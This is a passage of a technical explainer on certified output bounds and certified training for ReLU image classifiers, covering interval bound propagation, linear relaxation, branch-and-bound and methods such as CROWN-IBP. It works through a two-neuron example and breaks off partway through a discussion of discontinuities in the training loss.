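# Training neural networks for tight certified bounds, and the restriction to ReLU activations

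## Certified output bounds and how they are computed

A certified output bound is a proven limit on what a neural network can output when its input varies within a given set. Researchers compute such bounds mostly for image classifiers, where changes too small for a person to notice can make an otherwise accurate network choose the wrong class. An image changed in this way is called an adversarial example, and a certified bound can rule out adversarial examples for a particular image and size of change. After ordinary training, the bounds that a computer can obtain in reasonable time are usually too far from the network's real behaviour to prove anything. Certified training therefore includes the bounds in the training loss, which produces networks that a program can check afterwards but reduces their accuracy. Most of this work uses networks whose only nonlinear function is the rectified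 linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input when that input is positive and zero otherwise.

### The verification problem

A classifier takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for every class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. We take one input x₀ whose correct class we know, and allow every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each coordinate. The number ε is called the perturbation radius, and for small colour images it is often 2/255 of a pixel's range. The allowed inputs form a box centred on x₀, called an ℓ∞ ball.

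The margin against a wrong class is the correct class's score minus the wrong class's score. The prediction is safe if every margin is positive everywhere in the box. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reduces the problem to the sign of the smallest margin over all allowed inputs and all wrong classes.

Nobody can find that number by trying every input. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even two permitted values per pixel give 2⁷⁸⁴ images (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, 2019). Attacks search more selectively. The usual one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes repeated small steps in the direction that raises the loss and moves the input back into the box whenever a step leaves it. But a failed attack doesn't prove that every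 input in the box is classified correctly. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an image of an eight that a seemingly robust network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps and 10 random restarts at a radius of 0.1. Exhaustive search then found an allowed image that the same network classified as a two.

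A verifier computes a lower bound on the smallest margin over all allowed inputs. The bound is sound if no allowed input violates it, and tight if it is close to the true minimum. An unsound bound cannot serve as proof, while a sound but loose bound may be too weak to prove a property that is true. Incomplete verifiers are sound but can fail in this second way. A complete verifier settles every property given enough time, which may be exponential in the size of the network because the exact problem is NP-complete. A method that is sound in theory can also become unsound when implemented. Singh and colleagues note that this happened to two earlier verifiers because they ignored floating-point rounding.

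All these certificates are deterministic, so if the computation is correct, no allowed input can violate them. Randomized smoothing is a separate technique that certifies a classifier by its behaviour under random noise. Its guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and it works best when the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the change to the input.

A network's standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its certified accuracy is the share of test inputs for which a verifier has proved that the classification is correct under every allowed perturbation. Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image, used a faster relaxation when the time ran out, and counted an image as attackable if both failed.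 Their certified figures may therefore understate the networks' robustness.

### Interval bound propagation

A network with two inputs is enough to compare the methods. The following one is the first hidden layer of an example by Singh and colleagues, with the sum of its neurons as output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ + h₂,

where x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1]. In other words, x₀ = (0, 0) and ε = 1. When both neurons are active, x₂ cancels and y = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only h₁ is active, y = x₁ + x₂, again at most 2, and h₂ alone has the same limit. With neither active, y is 0. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2].

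This becomes a classification problem if y is the score of the wrong class and the correct class has a constant score of 2.5. The margin, 2.5 − y, never falls below 0.5, so the prediction is safe. To prove that it is safe, a verifier has to show that y stays below 2.5.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries a lower and an upper value for every neuron through the network, one layer at a time. For an affine layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b, Gowal and colleagues describe each interval by its centre μ (the average of its two ends) and its radius r (half its width). The layer maps them to

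μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W|r,

and the new interval runs from μ′ − r′ to μ′ + r′. Here |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute values are there because an input coordinate can push the output up or down by its radius times the size of its weight, whatever the sign of that weight, and in the worst case all the coordinates push the same way. The ReLU needs no such device. It is an increasing function, so its output lies between its values at the two ends of the interval, and the same holds for any other increasing activation.

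In the example, both sums have centre 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, which gives [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, each neuron lies in [0, 2], an interval with centre 1 and radius 1. The last layer adds the two centres and the two radii, so IBP encloses y in [0, 4]. The proof fails because the certified margin, 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, is negative.

The slack arises because IBP does not track that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. Each neuron can reach 2, so the bounds on each are exact, but they cannot both reach 2 at once, since that would require x₁ = 2. IBP includes this impossible combination when it bounds the output. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) isolates the effect in networks without activation functions. For two such layers, the best possible box has radius |W₂W₁|r, whereas IBP gives |W₂||W₁|r. The IBP radius can be larger because taking absolute values before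 multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling. If we delete the ReLUs from the example, W₂W₁ is (2, 0) and the true radius is 2, while |W₂||W₁| is (2, 2) and the IBP radius is 4.

IBP bounds are fast to compute. Gowal and colleagues estimate that they take about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. They also remove some slack at the end by merging the subtraction of two scores into the last affine layer and bounding the margin directly, which is tighter than bounding both scores and subtracting the intervals. Despite the looseness of its bounds, IBP remains at the core of all recent leading certified training methods, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026).

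### Linear relaxation and backward substitution

A tighter bound has to account for how neurons depend on inputs. Linear relaxation does this by enclosing each activation function between two straight lines, which makes the bound on a neuron a linear function of the neuron's input rather than a constant.

Let z be the input of a ReLU neuron and suppose that z lies in [l, u]. If l ≥ 0, the neuron passes z on unchanged; if u ≤ 0, it returns zero. Either way the neuron is stable, and a linear function replaces it without error. The neuron is unstable if l < 0 < u, and only then does the relaxation lose anything. For an unstable neuron Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, use the bounds

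αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two end points of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u), and the graph lies on or below it. The lower line passes through the origin and stays on or below the graph for every permitted α, since αz is at most 0 when z is negative and at most z when z is positive. The paper's method, CROWN, extends to smooth activations by using different lines.

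The tightest convex region around the ReLU graph is a triangle, bounded below by both z and 0. Over [−2, 2] this triangle has area 2, the region with a single lower line of slope 0 or 1 has area 4, and the rectangle that IBP uses has area 8. Singh and colleagues use a single lower line because, with two, the number of constraints would grow exponentially with the number of substitution steps.

Backward substitution turns these lines into a bound on the output. It starts from the quantity of interest, here the margin m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, and works towards the input. Both neurons have the coefficient −1, so a lower bound on m requires an upper bound on each of them. With l = −2 and u = 2 the upper line is ½z + 1. Writing z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, we get

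m ≥ 2.5 − (½z₁ + 1) − (½z₂ + 1) = 0.5 − ½z₁ − ½z₂ = 0.5 − x₁.

The input x₂ cancels, as it does in the real network when both neurons are active. The smallest value of 0.5 − x₁ over the box is −0.5, so the proof still fails, though by less than with IBP. Equivalently, y ≤ x₁ + 2 ≤ 3, whereas IBP gives y ≤ 4 and the true maximum is 2.

Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, write the general rule as follows. Suppose the margin is at least A·h + c, where h is the vector of outputs of some layer. Wherever an entry of A is positive, substitute the lower line of that neuron; wherever it is negative, substitute the upper line. Then substitute the affine layer underneath, which needs no relaxation, and collect the new coefficients and the new constant. Repeating this down to the input gives m ≥ A₀·x + c, and the minimum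 of that expression over the box is

A₀·x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + c,

where ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the example A₀ = (−1, 0) and c = 0.5, so the formula returns 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 as before. Absolute values enter only at this last step, after all the matrices have been multiplied, and so the cancellations survive.

The remaining slack comes from the relaxed ReLUs. At x = (1, 0), both neurons have input 1 and output 1, but the upper line allows each an output of 1.5. A linear program over the full triangles would also give a bound of 3, because the triangle's extra lower limit does not tighten the upper bound on y.

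The lower bound on y depends heavily on the slope α. Slope 0 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. Slope ½, parallel to the upper line, gives y ≥ x₁ ≥ −1, and slope 1 gives y ≥ 2x₁ ≥ −2. Zhang and colleagues and Singh and colleagues both pick whichever of the slopes 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the lines. On the interval [−2, 2] the two areas are equal, so the result depends on how each method breaks ties. Singh and colleagues select 0, which gives the best of the three bounds, and Zhang and colleagues select 1, which gives the worst. Area is a reasonable guide to the slope, but it doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses the neuron's output. Choosing the slope by area still helps on average. In tests on two networks with 1,024 neurons per layer, Zhang and colleagues certified radii 19 to 26 percent larger than those of Fast-Lin, an earlier method that requires parallel lines.

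Bounding the margin between two scores directly can prove a property that bounding each score separately cannot. The full network of Singh and colleagues has a second hidden layer and two output scores, for which their method finds the intervals [1, 5.5] and [0, 2]. These overlap, and subtracting them gives a lower bound of only −1 on the first score minus the second. Substituting this difference back to the input as a single expression raises the lower bound to 1, which proves that the first score is always larger.

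All of this requires the interval [l, u] for every unstable neuron. A verifier obtains it by treating the neuron as if it were the network's output and running the same substitution from there, layer after layer. This step takes most of the computation. Zhang and colleagues put the total on the order of m²n³ operations for m layers of n neurons, and they could bound a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. That is fast for a single certificate but slow for training, which would have to repeat the calculation for every image at every step.

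On a smaller box, with x₀ = (0.8, 0) and ε = 0.2, both neurons receive values in [0.4, 1.2], so both are stable and y = 2x₁, with true range [1.2, 2]. Linear bounds are exact here, but IBP returns [0.8, 2.4], which is twice as wide. Removing unstable neurons is therefore enough to make linear relaxation tight, but IBP also needs weights that cause little cancellation between neurons.

### Branch-and-bound

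When a relaxation is too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. The natural place to split a ReLU is zero, since the neuron is linear on either side. Once every ReLU is fixed as active or inactive, the network is an affine function and the remaining check is easy. However, N neurons can have up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive states, which is too many to list (*Learning to Split*, 2025).

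Branch-and-bound avoids most of the list by splitting only where the bound does not yet suffice. In the example the starting bound on the margin is −0.5. Split the first neuron at zero:

- If z₁ ≤ 0, then h₁ = 0 and y ≤ ½z₂ + 1 ≤ 2. The margin is at least 0.5, and this case needs no further work.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then h₁ = z₁ and y ≤ z₁ + ½z₂ + 1. At x = (1, 1) this still equals 3, so the case stays open.

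Splitting the second neuron settles the open case. The output is 2x₁ when z₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ when z₂ ≤ 0, and neither exceeds 2. These two cases, together with the branch where the first neuron is inactive, prove y ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum. That branch never required splitting the second neuron. If the constant score of the correct class had been 1.9 instead of 2.5, the search would have found a counterexample such as (1, 0), where the margin is −0.1.

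A verifier must use the constraints that define each case. When both neurons are active, y = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2 over the whole box. But this case only contains inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, and adding the two inequalities gives 2x₁ ≥ 0. Shi and colleagues build such constraints into the linear bounds with Lagrange multipliers, which are adjustable weights on the inequalities. In this example, a weight of 1 on each inequality gives the exact lower bound of 0.

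The general procedure maintains a pool of open cases. It takes one out, splits it in two on a neuron, computes a new bound for each half and discards any half whose bound is positive. The property holds if the pool becomes empty and fails if an allowed input has a negative margin. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) brought earlier verifiers under this scheme, and *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes it as the basis of most modern verifiers.

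Much of the research since 2017 concerns which case to examine next and which neuron to split. A poor choice leaves the bound unchanged, as in the open case above. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) introduced a rule called BaBSR, which roughly estimates how much each possible split would raise the lower bound. The version of the search in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) always continues with the case whose lower bound is worst, and runs the real network on the solution of each relaxed problem to look for a counterexample.

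A verifier can also split the input box instead of the neurons. In the example, this works about equally well. Cutting the range of x₁ at 0 and then at 0.5 gives three boxes with upper limits on y of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4, all below the required 2.5. No finite number of such cuts brings the limit down to exactly 2, however. An image has thousands of coordinates, and cutting the range of one tightens the bound only slightly. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) reports that splitting ReLUs is far more efficient for high-dimensional inputs.

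### Bounds on the worst-case loss

Training uses a loss rather than a yes-or-no verdict, so the aim is to reduce the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of an input can cause. Computing it exactly is as hard as exact verification, but two substitutes bound it, one from below and one from above.

An attack gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the input it finds is allowed and the loss there cannot exceed the worst case. A verifier gives an upper bound when each margin in the loss is replaced by its certified lower bound. For this to hold, the loss must rise with the scores of the wrong classes and depend only on differences between scores, as De Palma (2026) states in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, meets both conditions. With more than two classes, the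 upper bound can exceed the worst case even when each margin bound is exact, because the margins may reach their minima at different inputs.

With two classes the cross-entropy for a margin m is log(1 + e^(−m)), and the example gives these values:

| Source of the value | y | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD started at (−0.5, 0) | 0 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| True worst case | 2 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | −0.5 | 0.97 |
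| IBP | 4 | −1.5 | 1.70 |

The attack in the table does badly because both neurons are inactive at its starting point, so the gradient is zero and PGD never moves. This happens at a quarter of the possible starting points, and a random restart from almost any other point would reach the true maximum. In a large network, nobody knows whether the restarts have found the true maximum.

Adversarial training minimises the lower value, and certified training minimises a loss that contains certified bounds. On real networks the two can differ enormously. De Palma trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, at a radius of 2/255. It correctly classified 88.23 percent of the test images without perturbation and 73.26 percent under a strong battery of attacks. Branch-and-bound, with up to 600 seconds per image, certified 1.2 percent of the first 500.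 A network of the same architecture trained with certified bounds in its loss reached 81.55 percent standard accuracy and 70.71 percent under attack, and branch-and-bound certified 64.4 percent of the same 500 images. The networks' accuracies under attack differ by less than three points, so the networks differ mainly in how much a verifier can prove about them.

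## Training on a certified bound

Certified training replaces the margins in the loss with their certified lower bounds and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The first such methods for deep networks date from 2017 and 2018 and differed mainly in the bound they used.

### The certified loss and its gradient

Let mⱼ be the certified lower bound on the margin against wrong class j. Cross-entropy depends only on differences between scores, so we can give the correct class a score of 0 and each wrong class a score of −mⱼ. The certified loss is then

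L = log(1 + Σⱼ e^(−mⱼ)),

where the sum runs over the wrong classes. With two classes, a margin bound of 0.5 costs log(1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.47 and a bound of −1 costs log(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. A bound of exactly 0 costs log 2 ≈ 0.69. If the loss is below log 2, the sum is below 1, so each of its terms is below 1 and every margin bound is positive. A low certified loss on an image therefore proves that the prediction is safe.

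The bound is a chain of matrix products, absolute values and simple nonlinear functions of the network's own weights, so automatic differentiation software can differentiate it just as it differentiates the network. With two classes, the derivative of the loss with respect to the bound m is −1/(1 + e^m), which is −0.38 at m = 0.5 and −0.73 at m = −1. An image without a certificate, at m = −1, thus changes the weights about twice as much as one with a small safety margin, at m = 0.5.

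A single linear score w·x + b is enough to see which weights the gradient shrinks. Its minimum over the box is w·x₀ + b − ε‖w‖₁, and the gradient of that minimum with respect to w is

x₀ − ε·sign(w).

A training step adds a multiple of this vector to w. The first part fits the data, as in ordinary training. The second part moves every non-zero weight towards zero by the same amount. This has the same effect as a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, except that it fades on images whose margin bound is already large.

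With a hidden ReLU layer, training shrinks the input weights of only some neurons. *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) derives the IBP gradient for this case. The bound uses the lowest possible output of each neuron that raises the margin and the highest possible output of each neuron that lowers it. If a margin-raising neuron is unstable, its lowest output is zero, so its input weights receive no gradient. The input weights of a margin-lowering neuron shrink whenever its highest output is positive.

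In the two-neuron example of the previous section, both neurons lower the margin and x₀ is zero, so a gradient step only shrinks the input weights. If we hold the output weights fixed and take one step of size 0.1, all four input weights fall from 1 to about 0.92 in absolute value. The IBP margin bound rises from −1.5 to −1.17, and the loss falls from 1.70 to 1.44. The true worst-case margin also rises, from 0.5 to 0.66.

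In deeper networks, IBP shrinks some weights more than others. A layer maps the radius r to |W|r, so the derivative with respect to a weight is proportional to the radius of the interval it multiplies, and weights on wide intervals shrink fastest. Linear relaxation takes absolute values only at the input, so the gradient shrinks the combined coefficients instead, and individual weights can stay large if their effects cancel.

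### Wong and Kolter's dual relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained deep ReLU networks on a linear relaxation. They enclosed each unstable ReLU in its triangle, which turns the search for the smallest margin into a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints. Solving one for every image and every wrong class would have been far too slow. But a linear minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem in which any feasible solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the original minimum.

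The dual variables can be computed by a backward pass through the network's weights, almost identical to the one that computes gradients in ordinary training. One backward pass therefore gives a bound without a linear programming solver. The dual has one free parameter between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron, which Wong and Kolter fixed at u/(u − l). This is the slope of the upper line of the ReLU relaxation, so their bound is the same as the one from backward substitution with parallel upper and lower lines. They computed the intervals [l, u] layer by layer with the same method.

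Papers of this period report errors instead of accuracies, and the certified error is 100 percent minus the certified accuracy. On MNIST at a radius of 0.1, with pixel values between 0 and 1, a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers reached a certified error of 5.82 percent. A concurrent method by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which applied only to two-layer networks, guaranteed an error of at most 35 percent. The four-layer network's standard error was 1.80 percent, compared with 1.07 percent after ordinary training. PGD raised the error of the ordinarily trained network to 81.68 percent, and the relaxation could not certify any of its predictions.

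The loss of accuracy was larger on harder data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, Wong and Kolter certified all but 34.53 percent of the test images at a radius of 0.1, and the standard error rose from 9.36 to 21.73 percent. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the certified error at a radius of 0.01 was 40.67 percent in their table and 42.09 percent in their text.

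The method was also slow. The MNIST network took about five hours to train on one GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training, because the bounds require a separate pass for every input coordinate and every unstable neuron. *Scaling Provable Adversarial Defenses* (Wong, Schmidt, Metzen and Kolter, 2018) replaced many of these passes with estimates from random projections. This made training on CIFAR-10 feasible, with certified errors of 46.11 percent at 2/255 and 78.22 percent at 8/255.

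### DiffAI

In *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018), Mirman, Gehr and Vechev used abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis. It runs a program on whole sets of values at once, using simple shapes that are certain to contain every value the program could produce. Their system, DiffAI, applied this to neural networks and differentiated through the shapes. Its shapes included boxes, which amount to IBP, and zonotopes, which are tighter because they can represent two neurons' dependence on the same inputs.

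*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) credits DiffAI with showing that boxes scale to much larger networks than Raghunathan's method could handle at the time. It lists DiffAI's certified error as 3.4 percent on MNIST at a perturbation radius of 0.1 and 47.8 percent on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255.

It is less clear how DiffAI compares with the later IBP training. Gowal and colleagues left DiffAI out of their main comparison because the two groups normalised images differently, so the radii did not correspond. They report confirming with the DiffAI group that their own results were significantly better. But DiffAI's 47.8 percent is lower than the 49.98 percent that Gowal and colleagues reached at 2/255, and whether DiffAI did better there depends on whether the radii match.

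### IBP training and its schedules

Gowal and colleagues showed that boxes alone were enough if the training procedure was right. They used cross-entropy and merged the last layer into the margin, as described above. On their smallest network, on MNIST at a radius of 0.4, the two changes together lowered the certified error by 5.15 percentage points compared with a softplus loss and no merging. They also mixed the certified loss with the ordinary one:

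L = κ·ℓ(z, y) + (1 − κ)·ℓ(ẑ(ε), y).

Here ℓ is cross-entropy, y the correct class and z the ordinary scores. The worst-case scores ẑ(ε) combine the lowest score of the correct class with the highest score of every other class. The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 or 0, while ε rises from 0 to the training radius.

For MNIST, training ran for 60,000 steps. The first 2,000 were ordinary training, and both values changed linearly over the next 10,000. CIFAR-10 needed a much longer ramp, which took 50,000 of 100,000 steps. The final training radius was often larger than the test radius, by 10 percent on CIFAR-10, because the resulting networks generalised better.

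Training must increase ε gradually because IBP bounds explode in an untrained network. Consider neurons with 512 inputs each and random weights of variance 2/512, a common choice. The absolute values of a neuron's weights add up to about 25, so the layer multiplies the radius of an interval by about 25. When the interval is wide, the ReLU then cuts off roughly half of it. Each layer therefore widens the intervals by a factor of about 13, and three layers widen them by a factor of about 2,000, whereas the actual activations stay roughly the same size.

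If training starts at the full radius, the margin bounds therefore consist almost entirely of interval width, and the gradient mostly shrinks the weights. Training can end with all weights at zero. Every class then has the same score, so the certified loss on ten classes is log 10 ≈ 2.3, far below its starting value, but the output no longer depends on the image.

Gowal and colleagues found that no network trained without the ε schedule on MNIST at ε = 0.4 exceeded 11.35 percent accuracy. This is the share of ones, the most common digit, in the test set, so the networks very probably gave the same answer for every image. The schedule starts ε at zero, so the worst-case scores initially equal the ordinary scores and the term ε·sign(w), which shrinks the weights, is zero. ε then grows slowly enough for the network to keep fitting the data while its weights adapt to the bound.

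The ordinary loss, weighted by κ, gives the optimiser a useful gradient while the bounds are still poor. If κ stays above zero to the end of training, the finished network keeps more of its standard accuracy.

IBP training was also fast. On the small MNIST network, one pass through the training set took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 for ordinary training, 8.5 for adversarial training and two minutes for the accelerated version of Wong and Kolter's method. Gowal and colleagues could therefore train larger networks and tune them more thoroughly. At a radius of 0.3 on MNIST, they reduced the best published certified error from 19.32 to 8.05 percent. They also certified a network on ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, for the first time. Its standard error was 84.04 percent, and its certified error at a radius of 1/255 was 93.87 percent. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would give an error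 of 99.9 percent.

Gowal and colleagues reported that IBP reduced the certified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from 78.22 percent to 67.96 percent. According to a footnote by Zhang and colleagues, who had asked them about the result, that network was also trained with an adversarial loss. IBP training alone gave 72.91 percent, about half the reported improvement. At 2/255, IBP did not beat the linear relaxation.

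### CROWN-IBP

Zhang and colleagues combined the two kinds of bound so that training would start from tighter values. Their method, CROWN-IBP, first runs IBP through the network to get an interval for every neuron. It then uses these intervals to relax the ReLUs and substitutes backward once, from the margins to the input. Full linear relaxation repeats the substitution for every hidden neuron, which in a network with L layers of n neurons takes about Ln times as much computation as an ordinary pass. The backward pass of CROWN-IBP takes only k times as much, where k is the number of classes.

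The loss uses a weighted average of the two margin bounds,

m = (1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN-IBP,

which is still a valid lower bound because both of its parts are. In the two-neuron example, moving β from 1 through ½ to 0 changes the bound from −0.5 to −1 and then −1.5, and the loss from 0.97 to 1.31 and 1.70.

Training starts at β = 1 and normally ends at β = 0, so the finished network relies on IBP alone. The tighter bound matters mostly at the beginning. Zhang and colleagues measured a large gap between the two bounds early in the ramp and almost none by the end, when the weights had adapted to IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they kept β at 1 throughout because linear relaxation had done better than IBP at small radii. Later work has tried to explain why IBP did better at large radii despite its looser bounds.

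The table gives standard error and certified error, in percent, from their comparison. The IBP and CROWN-IBP networks share an architecture, and each of their entries comes from the run with the lowest certified error among three schedules for κ. The linear-relaxation column gives results published by Wong, Schmidt, Metzen and Kolter, who used different networks.

| Dataset and radius | Linear relaxation | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
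|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.08 / 3.67 | 1.08 / 2.75 | 1.17 / 2.24 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 14.87 / 43.1 | 2.12 / 8.47 | 1.82 / 7.02 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 31.72 / 46.11 | 39.22 / 55.19 | 28.48 / 46.03 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.33 / 78.22 | 58.43 / 70.81 | 54.02 / 66.94 |

At 2/255, CROWN-IBP has nearly the same certified error as linear relaxation but a lower standard error. The certified errors for IBP and CROWN-IBP come from the fast bounds rather than a complete verifier, so they may somewhat overstate the true errors.

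CROWN-IBP also made training more stable. Zhang and colleagues trained eight medium-sized networks on each dataset with ramps of different lengths. IBP without the ordinary loss did not converge reliably on all the networks when the ramp was short, and CROWN-IBP's median and worst results were consistently better. CROWN-IBP still needed a ramp. Early IBP training required a ramp of hundreds of passes through the data, and Kaulen and colleagues credit later changes to initialisation and regularisation with shortening it.

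The choice of κ involves a trade-off between standard and certified accuracy. For CROWN-IBP at 8/255, lowering κ from 1 to 0.5 during training gave a standard error of 45.47 percent and a certified error of 69.55 percent. Keeping κ at 0 throughout lowered the certified error by 2.6 percentage points but raised the standard error by 8.6. Each pair of errors is therefore one point on a trade-off curve, and Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should compare methods along the whole curve.

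### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP still needs more computation as the number of classes grows, because it substitutes each margin back to the input separately. This matters little with ten classes but is prohibitive with ImageNet's 1,000. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced loss fusion, which removes this dependence by treating the loss as part of the network and bounding it directly.

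Cross-entropy is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of score differences. Since the logarithm is increasing, an upper bound on the sum gives an upper bound on the loss. Between any two points on its graph, an exponential lies below the straight line joining them, so it can be relaxed much like a ReLU. Because the sum is a single number however many classes there are, one backward substitution then covers all the classes together.

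Xu and colleagues claim to have made training about 100 times more efficient. This let them train networks on linear-relaxation bounds for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, and for downscaled ImageNet, where earlier methods of this kind had needed too much computation. Their software also derives the bounds automatically for any network a user defines, as standard software does with gradients. Previously, researchers had to derive and program the bounds by hand for each new architecture.

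### A convergence proof for IBP training

These experiments do not explain why gradient descent finds weights that make such loose bounds useful. Wang and colleagues proved that it does in a restricted case. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and is trained to distinguish two classes with the logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy. The hidden weights start as random draws from a normal distribution. The output weights are +1 or −1 at random, divided by the square root of the width, and stay fixed. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

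The theorem assumes that every input coordinate lies between ε and 1, that the length of each input vector is at least some positive constant, and that no two training inputs are parallel, even after any allowed perturbation of both. If ε is small enough and the hidden layer is wide enough, then with high probability, IBP training reaches zero certified error on the training set at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining loss shrinks by a constant factor per unit of time. IBP then certifies every training example, so the certified accuracy on the training set equals the true robust accuracy.

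The proof tracks the matrix of inner products between the gradients of the margin bounds of different training examples. This matrix determines how fast the bounds rise. If its smallest eigenvalue stays above a positive constant, the loss cannot stall before it reaches zero. Perturbations complicate the argument because they add terms with ε·sign(w) to the gradients and change which neurons count as active.

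The condition on ε is severe. For n training examples with d coordinates each, and a permitted failure probability δ, ε may be at most of the order of

δ²λ₀² / (d^2.5·n³),

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix at the start. There is also a second limit of a more complicated form. With the dimensions of MNIST, d = 784 and n = 60,000, the denominator is about 4 × 10²¹. Even if λ₀ were as large as d, the expression would be only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. Unless the constant that the theorem leaves unspecified is enormous, the result says nothing about radii such as 0.1. Above the limit, the analysis gives no guarantee at any width, and Wang and colleagues read this as a possible limitation of IBP training, since the corresponding results for ordinary training have no such restriction. The theorem also keeps ε fixed from the first step, so it leaves open why the gradual increase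 works at the radii where training fails without it.

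## Why looser bounds can train better networks

At large perturbation radii, linear relaxation is usually a worse bound to train on than IBP, even though it usually bounds a given network more tightly. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five bounds on one small convolutional network for MNIST in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. They first measured how tight each bound was on a normally trained network, using the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, where a larger area means a tighter bound. They then trained the same architecture on each bound at a radius of 0.3.

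| Bound | Area on the ordinary network | Certified accuracy after training on the bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP, with β kept at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Parallel lines (Wong and Kolter) | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

The hBox bound substitutes backward like CROWN but encloses each unstable ReLU in the rectangle that IBP uses. Certified accuracy falls as tightness rises, except between the last two rows, which are nearly equal.

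### Tightness before and after training

The areas in the table describe a network not trained for certification. Training on a bound changes the weights until that bound becomes tight, but other bounds may stay loose. On the IBP-trained network, IBP certified 86.8 percent of the test images, while the two full linear relaxations, CROWN and parallel lines, certified 12.4 and 46.7 percent. On the CROWN-trained network, IBP certified none of the images.

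Linear relaxation can do worse than IBP because it isn't always tighter. In the two-neuron example, a lower line of slope 1 gives y ≥ −2, whereas IBP gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. Linear relaxation is tighter on typical networks, but not necessarily on networks trained with IBP, which are atypical.

The bounds from hBox are never looser than those from IBP on any network. Jovanović and colleagues point out that, with a perfect optimiser, training on such a bound could not give a lower certified accuracy than IBP training. Yet hBox training reached only 83.7 percent certified accuracy, although hBox certifies 86.8 percent on the weights that IBP training found. Gradient descent on the hBox loss therefore did not find the better weights that existed. The same argument doesn't apply to CROWN, which certifies the IBP-trained network poorly.

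### Jumps and sensitivity in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the failure of the optimiser to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, which a network with a single weight w is enough to show:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1].

The neuron's input ranges over [w − 1, w + 1]. For w between −1 and 1, the neuron is unstable and the true minimum of y is 1, which IBP finds. CROWN chooses the lower line that gives the relaxation the smaller area. If w ≤ 0, that line has slope 0 and the lower bound is also 1, but if w > 0, it has slope 1 and the lower bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past zero. Just above zero, a tiny decrease in w would raise the bound by almost 1, but the gradient favours increasing w because it measures only the slope on that side of the jump.

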